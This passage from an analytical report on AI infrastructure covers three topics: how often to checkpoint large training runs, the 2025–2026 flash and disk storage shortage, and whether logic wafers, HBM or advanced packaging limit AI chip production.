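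A 4.9-terabyte checkpoint spread over 16,384 chips is about 300 megabytes per chip, within the range of 1 megabyte to 4 gigabytes that Meta reported. Meta's storage could write the whole checkpoint in 2.4 seconds at its sustained speed, but Meta still described these bursts as a major challenge because they briefly saturated the system. For text models, checkpoints determine how fast the storage has to be, and the storage is mostly idle between them.

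### How often to save

Frequent saves waste time, and rare saves waste more work when something breaks. Suppose the chips wait *δ* seconds for each save, engineers save every *T* seconds, and a failure comes every *M* seconds on average. Saving takes *δ*/*T* of the run's time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 seconds of work, so:

**share of time lost = *δ*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)**

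Setting the derivative to zero gives the Young-Daly rule, which engineers worked out for supercomputers long before anyone trained a language model:

**best interval = √(2*δM*)**

At that interval the two kinds of waste are equal and add up to √(2*δ*/*M*). Restarting also takes time after every failure, but that time doesn't depend on the interval.

Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions over 54 days. Engineers can save just before a planned stop, which covers 47 of them, but the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours (11,135 seconds). If each save made the chips wait 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 30 × 11,135) = 817 seconds, about 14 minutes, and the run would lose 7.3% of its time to saving and redoing lost work.

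The next table repeats the calculation for other save times and for a cluster of 100,000 chips that fails every 30 minutes (the same failure rate per chip).

| Chips wait per save | 16,384 chips: save every | Time lost | 100,000 chips: save every | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 10.4% | 7.7 minutes | 26% |
| 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 7.3% | 5.5 minutes | 18% |
| 10 seconds | 7.9 minutes | 4.2% | 3.2 minutes | 11% |
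| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% | 1 minute | 3.3% |

Meta reported that more than 90% of the Llama 3 run's time went to useful training. A 30-second wait would have used most of the remaining 10%, leaving about five minutes per failure to find the fault and restart, so the real wait was probably shorter.

Saving twice or half as often as the formula suggests raises the loss by only 25%. Cutting the save time to a quarter halves the loss, which is why *GoCkpt* (2025) concludes that the time to save and load a checkpoint matters more than the interval.

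*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a smaller training run, on 504 GPUs, which failed every 56.2 hours. Saves took 18 to 31.7 seconds, so the rule suggests saving every 45 to 60 minutes. In one stage the engineers saved every 2.2 hours, which by the formula wasted less than one percentage point more of their time than the suggested interval would have. Failures destroyed 0.98 hours of work on average, close to half the interval, as the rule assumes. Individual losses varied widely, though. When operators stopped the run just after a save, they lost three to six minutes of work, while unexpected failures often destroyed two to three hours.

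*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, and reports that training used a 48-minute interval between saves. That interval is best if a save takes 48 seconds and the run fails once a day, or if a save takes 96 seconds and the run fails twice a day.

Engineers now try to nearly eliminate the wait. The chips copy their state to nearby memory or flash, then resume training while the server sends the copy to shared storage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this method and gives about 30 seconds as the time to write a 70-billion-parameter model to flash inside the servers. It also advises keeping only the last three checkpoints. If Meta had saved a checkpoint every 14 minutes for 54 days and kept them all, they would have filled 27 petabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for the last three.

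The network that leads to storage is often slower than the one between chips, and *FFTrainer* (2025) identifies it as a possible bottleneck. The paper warns that frequent saves slow training even when they run in the background. The loss can still be very small. In a simulation of a run like Llama 3's, *Checkmate* (2025) found that saves blocking the chips for only 10 milliseconds would use up 448 chip-hours a day, about 0.1% of the cluster's time.

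### What changes at 100,000 chips

The time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips, according to measurements cited in *SPARe* (2026). Llama 3 had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, which gives the 30 minutes in the table. Meta's later run on about 32,000 chips did better, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight chips to a server, that would be a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips, but Salpekar and colleagues put the real figure at 18 minutes. The difference may be that a new cluster fails more often until engineers have removed its faulty parts.

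The difference matters because restarting 100,000 chips took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 50 minutes, a run would spend 80% of its time training. With one every 30 minutes it would spend 67%, and with one every 18 minutes only 44%, the figure that Salpekar and colleagues give. The 44% doesn't account for time spent on saves and repeated work. If each save blocked the chips for 10 seconds, the best interval between saves would be about 100 seconds. Saving and repeating work would then take up a fifth of the eight minutes between restarts, reducing the training share to about 35%.

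Little of the 10 minutes comes from storage. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The slow first step added minutes, and so did finding a replacement machine when no spare was standing by. Fetching and loading the checkpoint was part of a group of tasks whose total time barely grew with cluster size. Tests at this scale are so expensive that the team couldn't repeat them to average out the noise.

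Meta's remedy was to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The restarted chips copy the current state from the memory of servers in a healthy group instead of reading it from storage. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes, which raises the training share to 80%.

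Meta still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, in case the whole system has to restart. With ordinary recovery, that interval would be too long, because a run that trains for eight minutes between failures would rarely reach its next save.

Storage can be slower if some failures are repaired without loading a checkpoint. If a share *h* of failures needs no checkpoint, the mean time between the remaining ones rises from *M* to *M*/(1 − *h*). *Leto* (2026), a system that recovers on the surviving hardware, uses this correction. When three-quarters of failures need no checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints doubles, and the time lost to saving them and repeating work halves. So the largest clusters don't necessarily need faster storage in proportion to their size.

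Storage faults rarely stop a training run. Flash drives caused 3 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training. In the 32,000-chip run they caused 4.4% of interruptions, partly because a firmware bug left drives unable to accept new data.

### Conversations that spill onto flash

A conversation's KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 64,000-token conversation needs 8.4 gigabytes, about a tenth of an H100's memory.

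Reading a long conversation's cache back from flash can take seconds, according to *TripleKV* (2026). Standard software makes the delay worse by starting to read only when the next request arrives, even though an agent waiting for a tool to finish will predictably send another request. Caches also last longer, because users ask many questions about the same document and agents keep returning to the same history, so *Swarm* (2026) treats the cache as long-lived data that belongs on drives.

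Whether flash saves time depends on the software. *Tutti* (2026) tested a 64,000-token input, three-quarters of which was already in the cache. With the cache on flash, the chips spent more than 70% of the response time waiting, and with newer inference software, recomputing the cache was faster than reading it from flash. But recomputing uses scarce chip time, so operators have a strong reason to fix the software instead.

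Buyers seem to agree. The market research firm TrendForce expects the amount of flash that companies buy for their data centers to grow more than 80% in 2026, and it attributes the purchases increasingly to running AI rather than training it, according to *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. In December, TrendForce named KV caches and retrieval databases as the main reasons the five largest listed flash makers had over $86 billion in revenue in the third quarter, 25% more than in the second, according to the same site's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2%*.

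### Why clusters still use hard disks

A training site usually stores data in three layers. Flash drives inside the servers hold the newest checkpoint and the next batches of data. Shared flash, which every server can reach over the network, holds the current data set and recent checkpoints. Hard disks hold everything else, including raw data, old checkpoints and logs.

Clusters still use disks because they are cheap. In August 2026 a 30-terabyte data-center flash drive cost $22,600, or $753 a terabyte, while a disk of the same size cost $1,216, or $41 a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. A year earlier the prices were $3,460 and $495, a ratio of seven. The next table shows the cost of filling a 240-petabyte system, the size of Meta's, with 8,000 drives at these prices.

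| Mix of drives | Third quarter of 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All flash | $28 million | $181 million |
| 10% flash, 90% disk | $6 million | $27 million |
| All disk | $4 million | $10 million |

The 24,576 H100s in Meta's cluster would cost about $640 million at $26,000 each. All-flash storage would add 4% to that at the 2025 price and 28% at the 2026 price. Putting only a tenth of the data on flash would bring the 2026 figure back down to 4%.

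An all-disk system would be too slow. A large disk reads roughly 250 megabytes a second when the data is in one long stretch, so 8,000 of them could just match the 2 terabytes a second that Meta's system sustains, but would fall far short of its peak of 7 terabytes a second. Disks also slow down drastically when software reads many small pieces from different places, as it does to shuffle training data.

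These prices come from VDURA, which sells systems that mix flash and disks and so benefits when flash looks expensive. VDURA priced a 25-petabyte system at $51.6 million with flash alone and $12.9 million with a mix. At its own drive price, the flash for 25 petabytes costs $19 million, so most of the $51.6 million is for something other than drives. It has also revised its flash price for early 2026 from $10,950 to $17,500. Still, the newspaper Nikkei also put flash at around 20 times the price of disk, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%*.

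### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The storage shortage began with hard disks. In September 2025 TrendForce reported that cloud companies facing long waits for disks were switching to flash, and I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25* describes the rush of orders that followed. Kundu reported in *Data centers are now hoarding SSDs as hard drive supplies dry up* that delivery times for data-center disks soon passed two years. Buyers chose QLC flash, which stores four bits in each cell instead of three. It is cheaper but slower and wears out sooner.

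Contract prices for flash then rose 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026 and 70–75% in the second, and they are forecast to rise another 10–15% in the third. Together these increases would roughly triple the price in nine months.

Large buyers responded by signing long contracts, some of them with SanDisk for as long as five years. Tom's Hardware's *Crushing shortages have pushed long-term supply agreements for SSDs and HDDs* reported those terms and quoted Seagate's chief executive as saying that the company had allocated almost all its capacity for data-center disks through 2027. By late October 2026 the allocation covered most of 2028 and, for some cloud customers, reached 2030, according to 鲍's *希捷电话会：产能已锁至2028*, a Chinese account of Seagate's earnings call. Western Digital's chief executive spoke of demand from its seven biggest customers into 2031, but its finance chief added that contracts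 cover less of the volume, and still less of the price, in the later years, so these dates are weaker evidence of firm orders than they seem.

An analyst at the research firm IDC told IT Brew that storage suppliers serve the hyperscalers first and "everybody else has to fall in line" (*What an IT pro can do during the storage supply apocalypse*).

Disk makers have been slow to expand, partly by choice. Seagate holds its capital spending to 4–6% of revenue and won't build more drives. Instead, it plans to fit more data on each disk, which it expects to raise the capacity it ships by about 25% a year. Western Digital isn't adding drives either, and its price per terabyte rose 28% in a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC Slides Overnight Post-Earnings Despite Goldman's Upside Call*. Toshiba plans to double its capacity for AI data centers by fiscal 2027, but it supplies only a little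 over 10% of the industry's storage capacity, so doubling would add about a tenth to the world's supply.

The flash market, by contrast, is weakening. In July 2026, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* forecast that the shortage would ease in the second half of 2027. By November, TrendForce was forecasting a surplus, with contract prices falling from the first quarter of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK Stock Falls Overnight*. Spot prices, which buyers without contracts pay, had already dropped more than 20%. TrendForce expects supply to grow 25–30% in 2027. Chinese cloud companies, short of GPUs and holding large stocks of drives, have cut their orders by more than American ones are adding. The forecast is very uncertain, since it changed so much in four months and flash makers have already committed about half their 2027 capacity under long contracts.

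The effect on budgets is large but hard to separate from the shortage of other memory. TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) that flash and working memory together would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure depended partly on rising prices, which TrendForce no longer expects for flash. Seagate's finance chief put disks at only a low- to mid-single-digit percentage of customers' capital spending, according to MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks*.

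### Common errors in storage estimates

- Leaving out the optimizer state. Counting two bytes per parameter instead of 12 makes the checkpoint six times too small.
- Confusing the time a save takes with the time the chips wait. Only the wait belongs in the Young-Daly rule. A background save may take minutes and block the chips for a second.
- Borrowing a failure rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives four to eight hours between failures for 512 GPUs. The 504-GPU run went 56 hours, and Llama 3's rate implies about 100.
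- Using last year's drive prices, or this year's contract price for a buyer who has no contract.
- Counting one forecast several times. Most news stories about flash prices in late 2026 repeat TrendForce.

### Whether storage slows training or only makes it dearer

So far the evidence suggests that storage is a cost rather than a limit on supply. Seagate alone shipped 220 exabytes (220,000 petabytes) of disk capacity in the quarter to early October 2026, so a system the size of Meta's would have taken about 0.1% of it. Checkpoints grow with the number of parameters, not the number of chips, and the slowest parts of recovery at 100,000 chips had little to do with drives. The Chinese order cuts also suggest that demand for storage follows the supply of chips, since companies that couldn't get GPUs didn't need the drives.

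A large developer would also pay much more for drives rather than let its chips stand idle. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 24,576 H100s idle for a month wastes $35 million. The drives for a mostly-disk system cost $27 million at August 2026 prices, so paying double for them would be cheaper than waiting a month. A shortage therefore raises costs for developers of this size, while a university or startup without a contract may have to wait.

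The argument that storage could be a real limit depends on demand from inference. If data-center buyers took 40% of the world's flash today (an illustrative figure), and their demand kept growing 80% a year while supply grew 28%, they would need 56% of it after one year, 79% after two and more than all of it after three. Phone and PC makers have already given up much of their share, so they can't make up the difference for long. Training would then compete with customers' conversations for drives, as it already does for chips. The Chinese cuts make 80% growth in 2027 unlikely, but no similar relief is in sight for disks, and Seagate's finance chief told investors in late November that the gap between supply and demand was widening.

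Direct evidence of a storage limit, as opposed to high prices, would be developers having chips installed and powered but unused because drives were late, or reporting that chips spent a growing share of each step waiting on reads. Developers would also save checkpoints much less often than the Young-Daly rule suggests because they lacked space or bandwidth, and large cloud companies as well as small buyers would be unable to get drives at any price. The closest sign today is in the disk market, where Seagate sells the small amount it makes beyond its contracts at substantially higher prices.

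## Finding which chip part limits production

An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, along with cheaper parts such as circuit boards, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many chips can be made. Packaging was the scarce part in 2023, but by early 2026 logic wafers and memory were scarcer. A forecaster who knows which part is scarce can estimate next year's output from the supply of that part and give less weight to announcements about the others.

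### The smallest input sets the output

Suppose AI chipmakers can get an amount *S* of some input in a year, and each chip uses *u* of it. That input alone would allow *S*/*u* chips. Since every chip needs all the inputs:

**output = the smallest value of *S*/*u* among all the inputs**

Nvidia's B300 has two logic dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. Assume, for illustration, that TSMC cuts 60 dies from each logic wafer and 70% of them work, that 16 chips fit on each packaging wafer, that 5% of chips fail in packaging, and that HBM costs $12 a gigabyte. A million B300s then need:

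- 2 million / (60 × 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 50,000 logic wafers
- 1 million / (16 × 0.95) ≈ 66,000 packaging wafers
- 1 million × 288 × $12 / 0.95 ≈ $3.6 billion of HBM

The next table compares these needs with the world's supply in 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI.

| Input | Supply in 2025 | Share used by 1 million B300s | Most B300s it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.8 million | 1.3% | 76 million |
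| Packaging wafers | 643,000 | 10% | 9.8 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | 10% | 9.6 million |

HBM supply would have limited the industry to 9.6 million B300s, even if it had made no other AI chip. Doubling the supply of logic wafers would not have raised that limit. Adding 10% more HBM would have raised it by only 2%, because packaging would then have run out. When two inputs are this close to being the limit, a forecaster has to track both.

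A part's cost is a poor guide to whether it is scarce. The four largest AI chip designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, and only $8.3 billion of that went to packaging, but they couldn't have shipped their chips without it.

### Capacity, share and lead time

The table gives AI chips the world's whole supply of each input, but phones and computers use some of it too. For each input, a forecaster needs to know the total capacity, the share that AI chips already use, and how long it takes to add more. Then:

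**largest possible growth = capacity growth × (largest share AI could get / its share now) / growth in use per chip**

Suppose capacity for making an input grows 20% in a year and each new AI chip uses 25% more of that input. If AI chips use 10% of the supply and their makers could outbid other buyers to raise that share to 50%, AI chip output can grow by a factor of 1.2 × 5 / 1.25 = 4.8. If AI chips already use 90%, output can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 × (100/90) / 1.25 = 1.07. AI chipmakers then have little supply left to take from other buyers, so they have to wait for suppliers to build more capacity.

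Prices, unfilled orders and how fully existing production lines are used show whether buyers want more of an input than they can get. A high AI share of an input's use does not prove that it is short. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, has few uses outside AI and scientific computing, so AI chips would take most of it even in a glut.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI applied the share test to 2025. It found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made with the 5-nanometer manufacturing generation or the newer 3-nanometer one). It concluded that packaging and HBM had been the main limits on AI chip production.

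Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is 400,000 wafers at about $20,000 each. TSMC makes roughly 90% of 3-nanometer wafers, so the world total was about 445,000. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth in between. For HBM, it uses statements by the memory maker Micron that the whole market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

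To estimate demand, Epoch AI converts its estimates of chip sales into wafers and HBM, with a calculation like the one for the B300. It then adds chips that used capacity but weren't sold. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 and had earlier written off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could no longer export to China.

Timing matters because capacity was growing by 12% to 16% a quarter. A chip sold in June went through packaging about eight weeks earlier, when there was less capacity. Epoch AI therefore counts two-thirds of the packaging and HBM for each quarter's chip sales in the previous quarter. For logic wafers, it assumes a lag of about ten weeks.

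Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, as it does for chip sales. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world made, which is impossible and gives some idea of the model's error. This almost never happened for packaging.

A later version of the model puts the shares at about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for logic. The logic share fell mainly because the estimate of world supply rose to 3.8 million wafers. The earlier version used about 3.2 million to 3.5 million, because it assumed a 16-week lag and so compared 2025's chips with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Both versions imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers.

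The yearly figures don't show that the main limit on production probably shifted during 2025, from packaging early in the year to HBM late in it. The four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83% to 86% after TSMC expanded that capacity. Their share of HBM rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to 97% a year later. Epoch AI trusts its yearly estimates more than its quarterly ones, and the 97% depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory it assigns to the last quarter of 2025.

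The "other" category is supply that the four designers didn't use. It mixes other customers' use with idle capacity and error, but it can still be informative. At the end of 2024 it reached more than a third of HBM supply, as Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect. It fell to 15% the next quarter.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. TrendForce's figures for the four designers' shares of HBM add up to 95%, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers of packaging in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The website SemiWiki's packaging shares for Google and AMD are also nearly the same as Epoch AI's, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI uses SemiWiki's capacity figures.

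The largest weakness for forecasting is that the 10% share for logic combines two generations of wafer, which made logic look much less likely to limit production than it was. Most of 2025's AI chips used 5-nanometer wafers, but Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7 use 3-nanometer wafers, of which the world made about 1.4 million in 2025. If the four designers had needed all 400,000 of their wafers from the 3-nanometer generation, they would have taken 28% of that supply, and doubling their output would have taken 56%. They would also have been competing with Apple, which probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI designers combined.

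### Packaging, then wafers and memory, then packaging again

Packaging was the binding constraint in 2023, and TSMC expanded it quickly:

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9× |
| 2026 | 106,000–130,000 (estimates) | 1.5–1.9× |
| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 (forecasts) | 1.5–2.1× |

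For much of 2024 and 2025, electric power for data centers, rather than chips, most often limited new AI capacity. CNAS reports that chips became the limit again in early 2026, and that SemiAnalysis by then considered packaging "tight but easing". That January, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said customers had told him to solve the silicon shortage first.

The easing in packaging didn't last. In July Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described shortages of packaging and of TSMC's two newest generations of logic wafer. By October TSMC was reportedly considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Packaging tools that used to arrive in three to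 six months were taking up to eight. Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the H100 generation, and Rubin could take seven times as long, so testing equipment may run short too.

Rough estimates suggest that TSMC's packaging capacity will be about 5% to 7% below demand in 2027, which could hold back chip output. Tom's Hardware cites growth in capacity from 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, while Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites growth from 130,000 to 200,000. If these are year-end figures and growth is steady, both pairs give about 2.0 million wafers for 2027. The research arm of the trade newspaper DIGITIMES expects customers to want 2.165 million that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

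Companies other than TSMC could close a gap that small. DIGITIMES expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to handle 466,000 wafers of similar work in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. Most of it would be for server processors that would otherwise compete with AI chips for TSMC's lines. Amazon plans to have Intel package some of its Trainium3 chips from the first half of 2027.

Growth in packaging wafers is a poor measure of growth in chip output because the packages are getting bigger. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and plans one 14 times that area, with up to 20 stacks of HBM, for 2028. If wafer capacity doubled while the number of chips per wafer fell from 16 to 10, output would rise by only 25%.

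### The strain on TSMC's 3-nanometer lines

TSMC ran its 3-nanometer lines at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 it has run them near or above 100%, partly by postponing maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers was about three times what the company could make. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and it has kept some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

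TSMC has added some 3-nanometer capacity by converting 5-nanometer tools. The 3-nanometer generation rose from 25% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while 5-nanometer fell from 36% to 28%. The conversion helps Rubin and the TPU v7 but leaves less capacity for older AI chips such as Blackwell, which need 5-nanometer wafers.

There is also less capacity left to take from phones. Smartphones accounted for 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, accounted for 68%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If high-performance computing took over all the phone makers' business, it would grow to only about 1.3 times its size. This figure is rough because it covers all of TSMC's chip generations and measures revenue rather than wafers, but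 it is far below the tenfold slack that the 2025 logic share suggested.

Most of the relief has to come from new factories, or fabs. TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, to do so in the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027. By spring 2026, customers had booked that capacity through 2028, but moving phone chips to it would free some 3-nanometer wafers for AI.

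### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, partly because each HBM die uses some of its area for vertical connections and fast data circuits, so it stores less for its size. Stacking also wastes dies. If each die in a stack of 12 joins correctly 98% of the time, only 78% of the stacks work (0.98¹²), and the good dies in a failed stack are usually lost too.

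The 288 gigabytes of HBM in one B300 take about as much wafer area as 1,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for more than 60 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so HBM per chip grew 3.6-fold in two generations.

Suppose memory makers use 20% of their wafers for HBM and then move another 10% of all wafers to it. HBM output rises by half, but ordinary memory output falls by an eighth. If a gigabyte of HBM takes 3.5 times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, total gigabytes fall by about 8%. The AI boom raises phone prices by reducing the supply of ordinary memory in this way. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, so taking everyone else's supply would at most double its use.

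Rising prices for ordinary memory have made HBM less attractive to produce. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest type, to cost $24 to $44 a gigabyte ($3 to $5.50 a gigabit) in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The brokerage GF Securities expects ordinary memory to peak at $16 a gigabyte that year, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* (2026). The wafer capacity used to make one gigabyte of HBM could instead produce three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory, worth $48 to $64 at that price. The two prices come from different forecasters, and memory makers also care about keeping customers such as Nvidia, but AI chipmakers may still have to pay more to keep that capacity.

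SK hynix, which makes over half of the world's HBM, said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Some customers were switching from 12-die stacks to eight-die stacks. The same 120 dies make ten 12-die stacks or 15 eight-die stacks, so a chipmaker can build up to 50% more chips. Each chip has less memory, unless denser dies make up the difference, but its H100e rating doesn't change.

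### Why suppliers were slow to expand

Three companies make nearly all the world's memory, down from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. Repeated gluts bankrupted most of the others. New memory factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so companies that invest when prices are high often finish building after prices have collapsed. In 2023, just as AI demand took off, the three remaining companies were losing money and cut their investment.

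TSMC had its own reasons for caution, including the duplicate orders customers placed from 2020 to 2022. TSMC and the major memory makers had lower capital spending in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even after ChatGPT came out. A new logic fab takes two to four years to build, so the supply available in 2026 depends largely on what a few companies decided before the size of the AI boom was clear.

TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and expects to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). By July 2026 it needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way (張, *台積電法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%*, 2026).

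Lack of money no longer limits the memory makers. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter and plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders this year. One of its new plants, costing $13 billion, will not start until 2030, according to Root.cz (2026). SK hynix also warned investors that adding fabs doesn't increase supply proportionally, because advanced memory takes more production steps and each new generation of DRAM adds less capacity per wafer than earlier generations did.

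Packaging capacity can grow fastest, because the tools arrive in less than a year if TSMC has a building ready. Most logic and memory fabs approved in 2026 will start producing in 2028 or later. These lead times make supply for the next two years easier to forecast than demand.

### Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments

Chip buyers have responded by ordering further ahead. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and reserve manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware attributes the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts. The next table compares the October schedule with the one in Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal 2028 starts in early 2027.

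| Fiscal year | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nearly all the increase is for fiscal 2028. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% that year, so its cost of sales would be 27% to 28% of revenue. At that rate, $203 billion of supplies would support about $725 billion to $750 billion in sales. Fiscal 2027 sales should be roughly $420 billion, and Nvidia forecasts 75% growth the following year, which would bring sales to about $735 billion. Nvidia has therefore already contracted for roughly the parts it needs to meet its forecast. This estimate is approximate because some of the parts may go into chips sold a year later and some costs aren't purchases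 from suppliers.

This makes the forecast of 75% growth more credible as a statement about supply, but it doesn't show that world output will grow as fast, since some of the supply Nvidia reserves would otherwise have gone to its competitors. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough packaging. Commitments add to world output only when they lead suppliers to expand. Nvidia has said it may offer suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand.

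Memory makers have used the shortage to get better terms. *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Micron has 26 multiyear agreements backed by $32 billion from customers, mostly in cash deposits, and that many of the agreements set minimum prices. *Samsung* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multiyear contracts. Such contracts make it less risky for memory makers to add capacity, but they leave less supply for buyers who didn't sign early.

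### Ways the test misleads

- Multiplying a year-end figure by 12. TSMC ended 2025 with capacity for about 66,000 packaging wafers a month, which suggests 792,000 for the year. It started at 39,000, so the real total was about 643,000.
- Comparing logic wafers with packaging wafers. They are different products, and one figure can't stand in for the other.
- Treating "sold out" as signed. SK hynix says its memory is effectively sold out through 2029, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) makes clear that this includes orders still under discussion. Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

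### When the shortages might ease

Forecasts for memory now differ by about three years. Infobae's *El exceso de stock bajará los precios de la memoria RAM* (2026) reports the earliest date, from an analyst at the South Korean firm BNK. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* (2026) reports TrendForce's two scenarios.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| BNK | Prices of PC memory fall from the second half of 2027 |
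| TrendForce, weak-demand case | Ordinary DRAM contract prices fall from the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| TrendForce, main case | They level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028 |
| GF Securities, main case | Ordinary DRAM prices halve in 2028 |
| Samsung | The shortage is worse in 2027 than in 2026 and lasts through 2028 |
| Micron | Supply is tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |
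| SK hynix | Demand exceeds supply through 2030 |

TrendForce and the manufacturers disagree less than they appear to, as Digitec's *Trendforce* (2026) points out, partly because TrendForce is forecasting the price of ordinary DRAM and the manufacturers are talking about all memory, including HBM. A product can also remain scarce after its price stops rising. But Micron's expectation of a tighter market in 2028 is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that prices will fall from the first quarter of that year. The manufacturers benefit when customers fear a shortage, but they also see the orders.

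BNK bases its case on customers stockpiling memory. It expects DRAM demand to grow 24% in 2026 and shipments 38%. If the market was balanced in 2025, customers would end 2026 with about six weeks of extra stock. Using that up over two quarters of 2027 would cut their new orders by nearly a fifth. However, when Chinese cloud companies reduced their orders for server memory in late 2026, North American companies bought most of the memory they gave up, which suggests that some buyers were still short of it.

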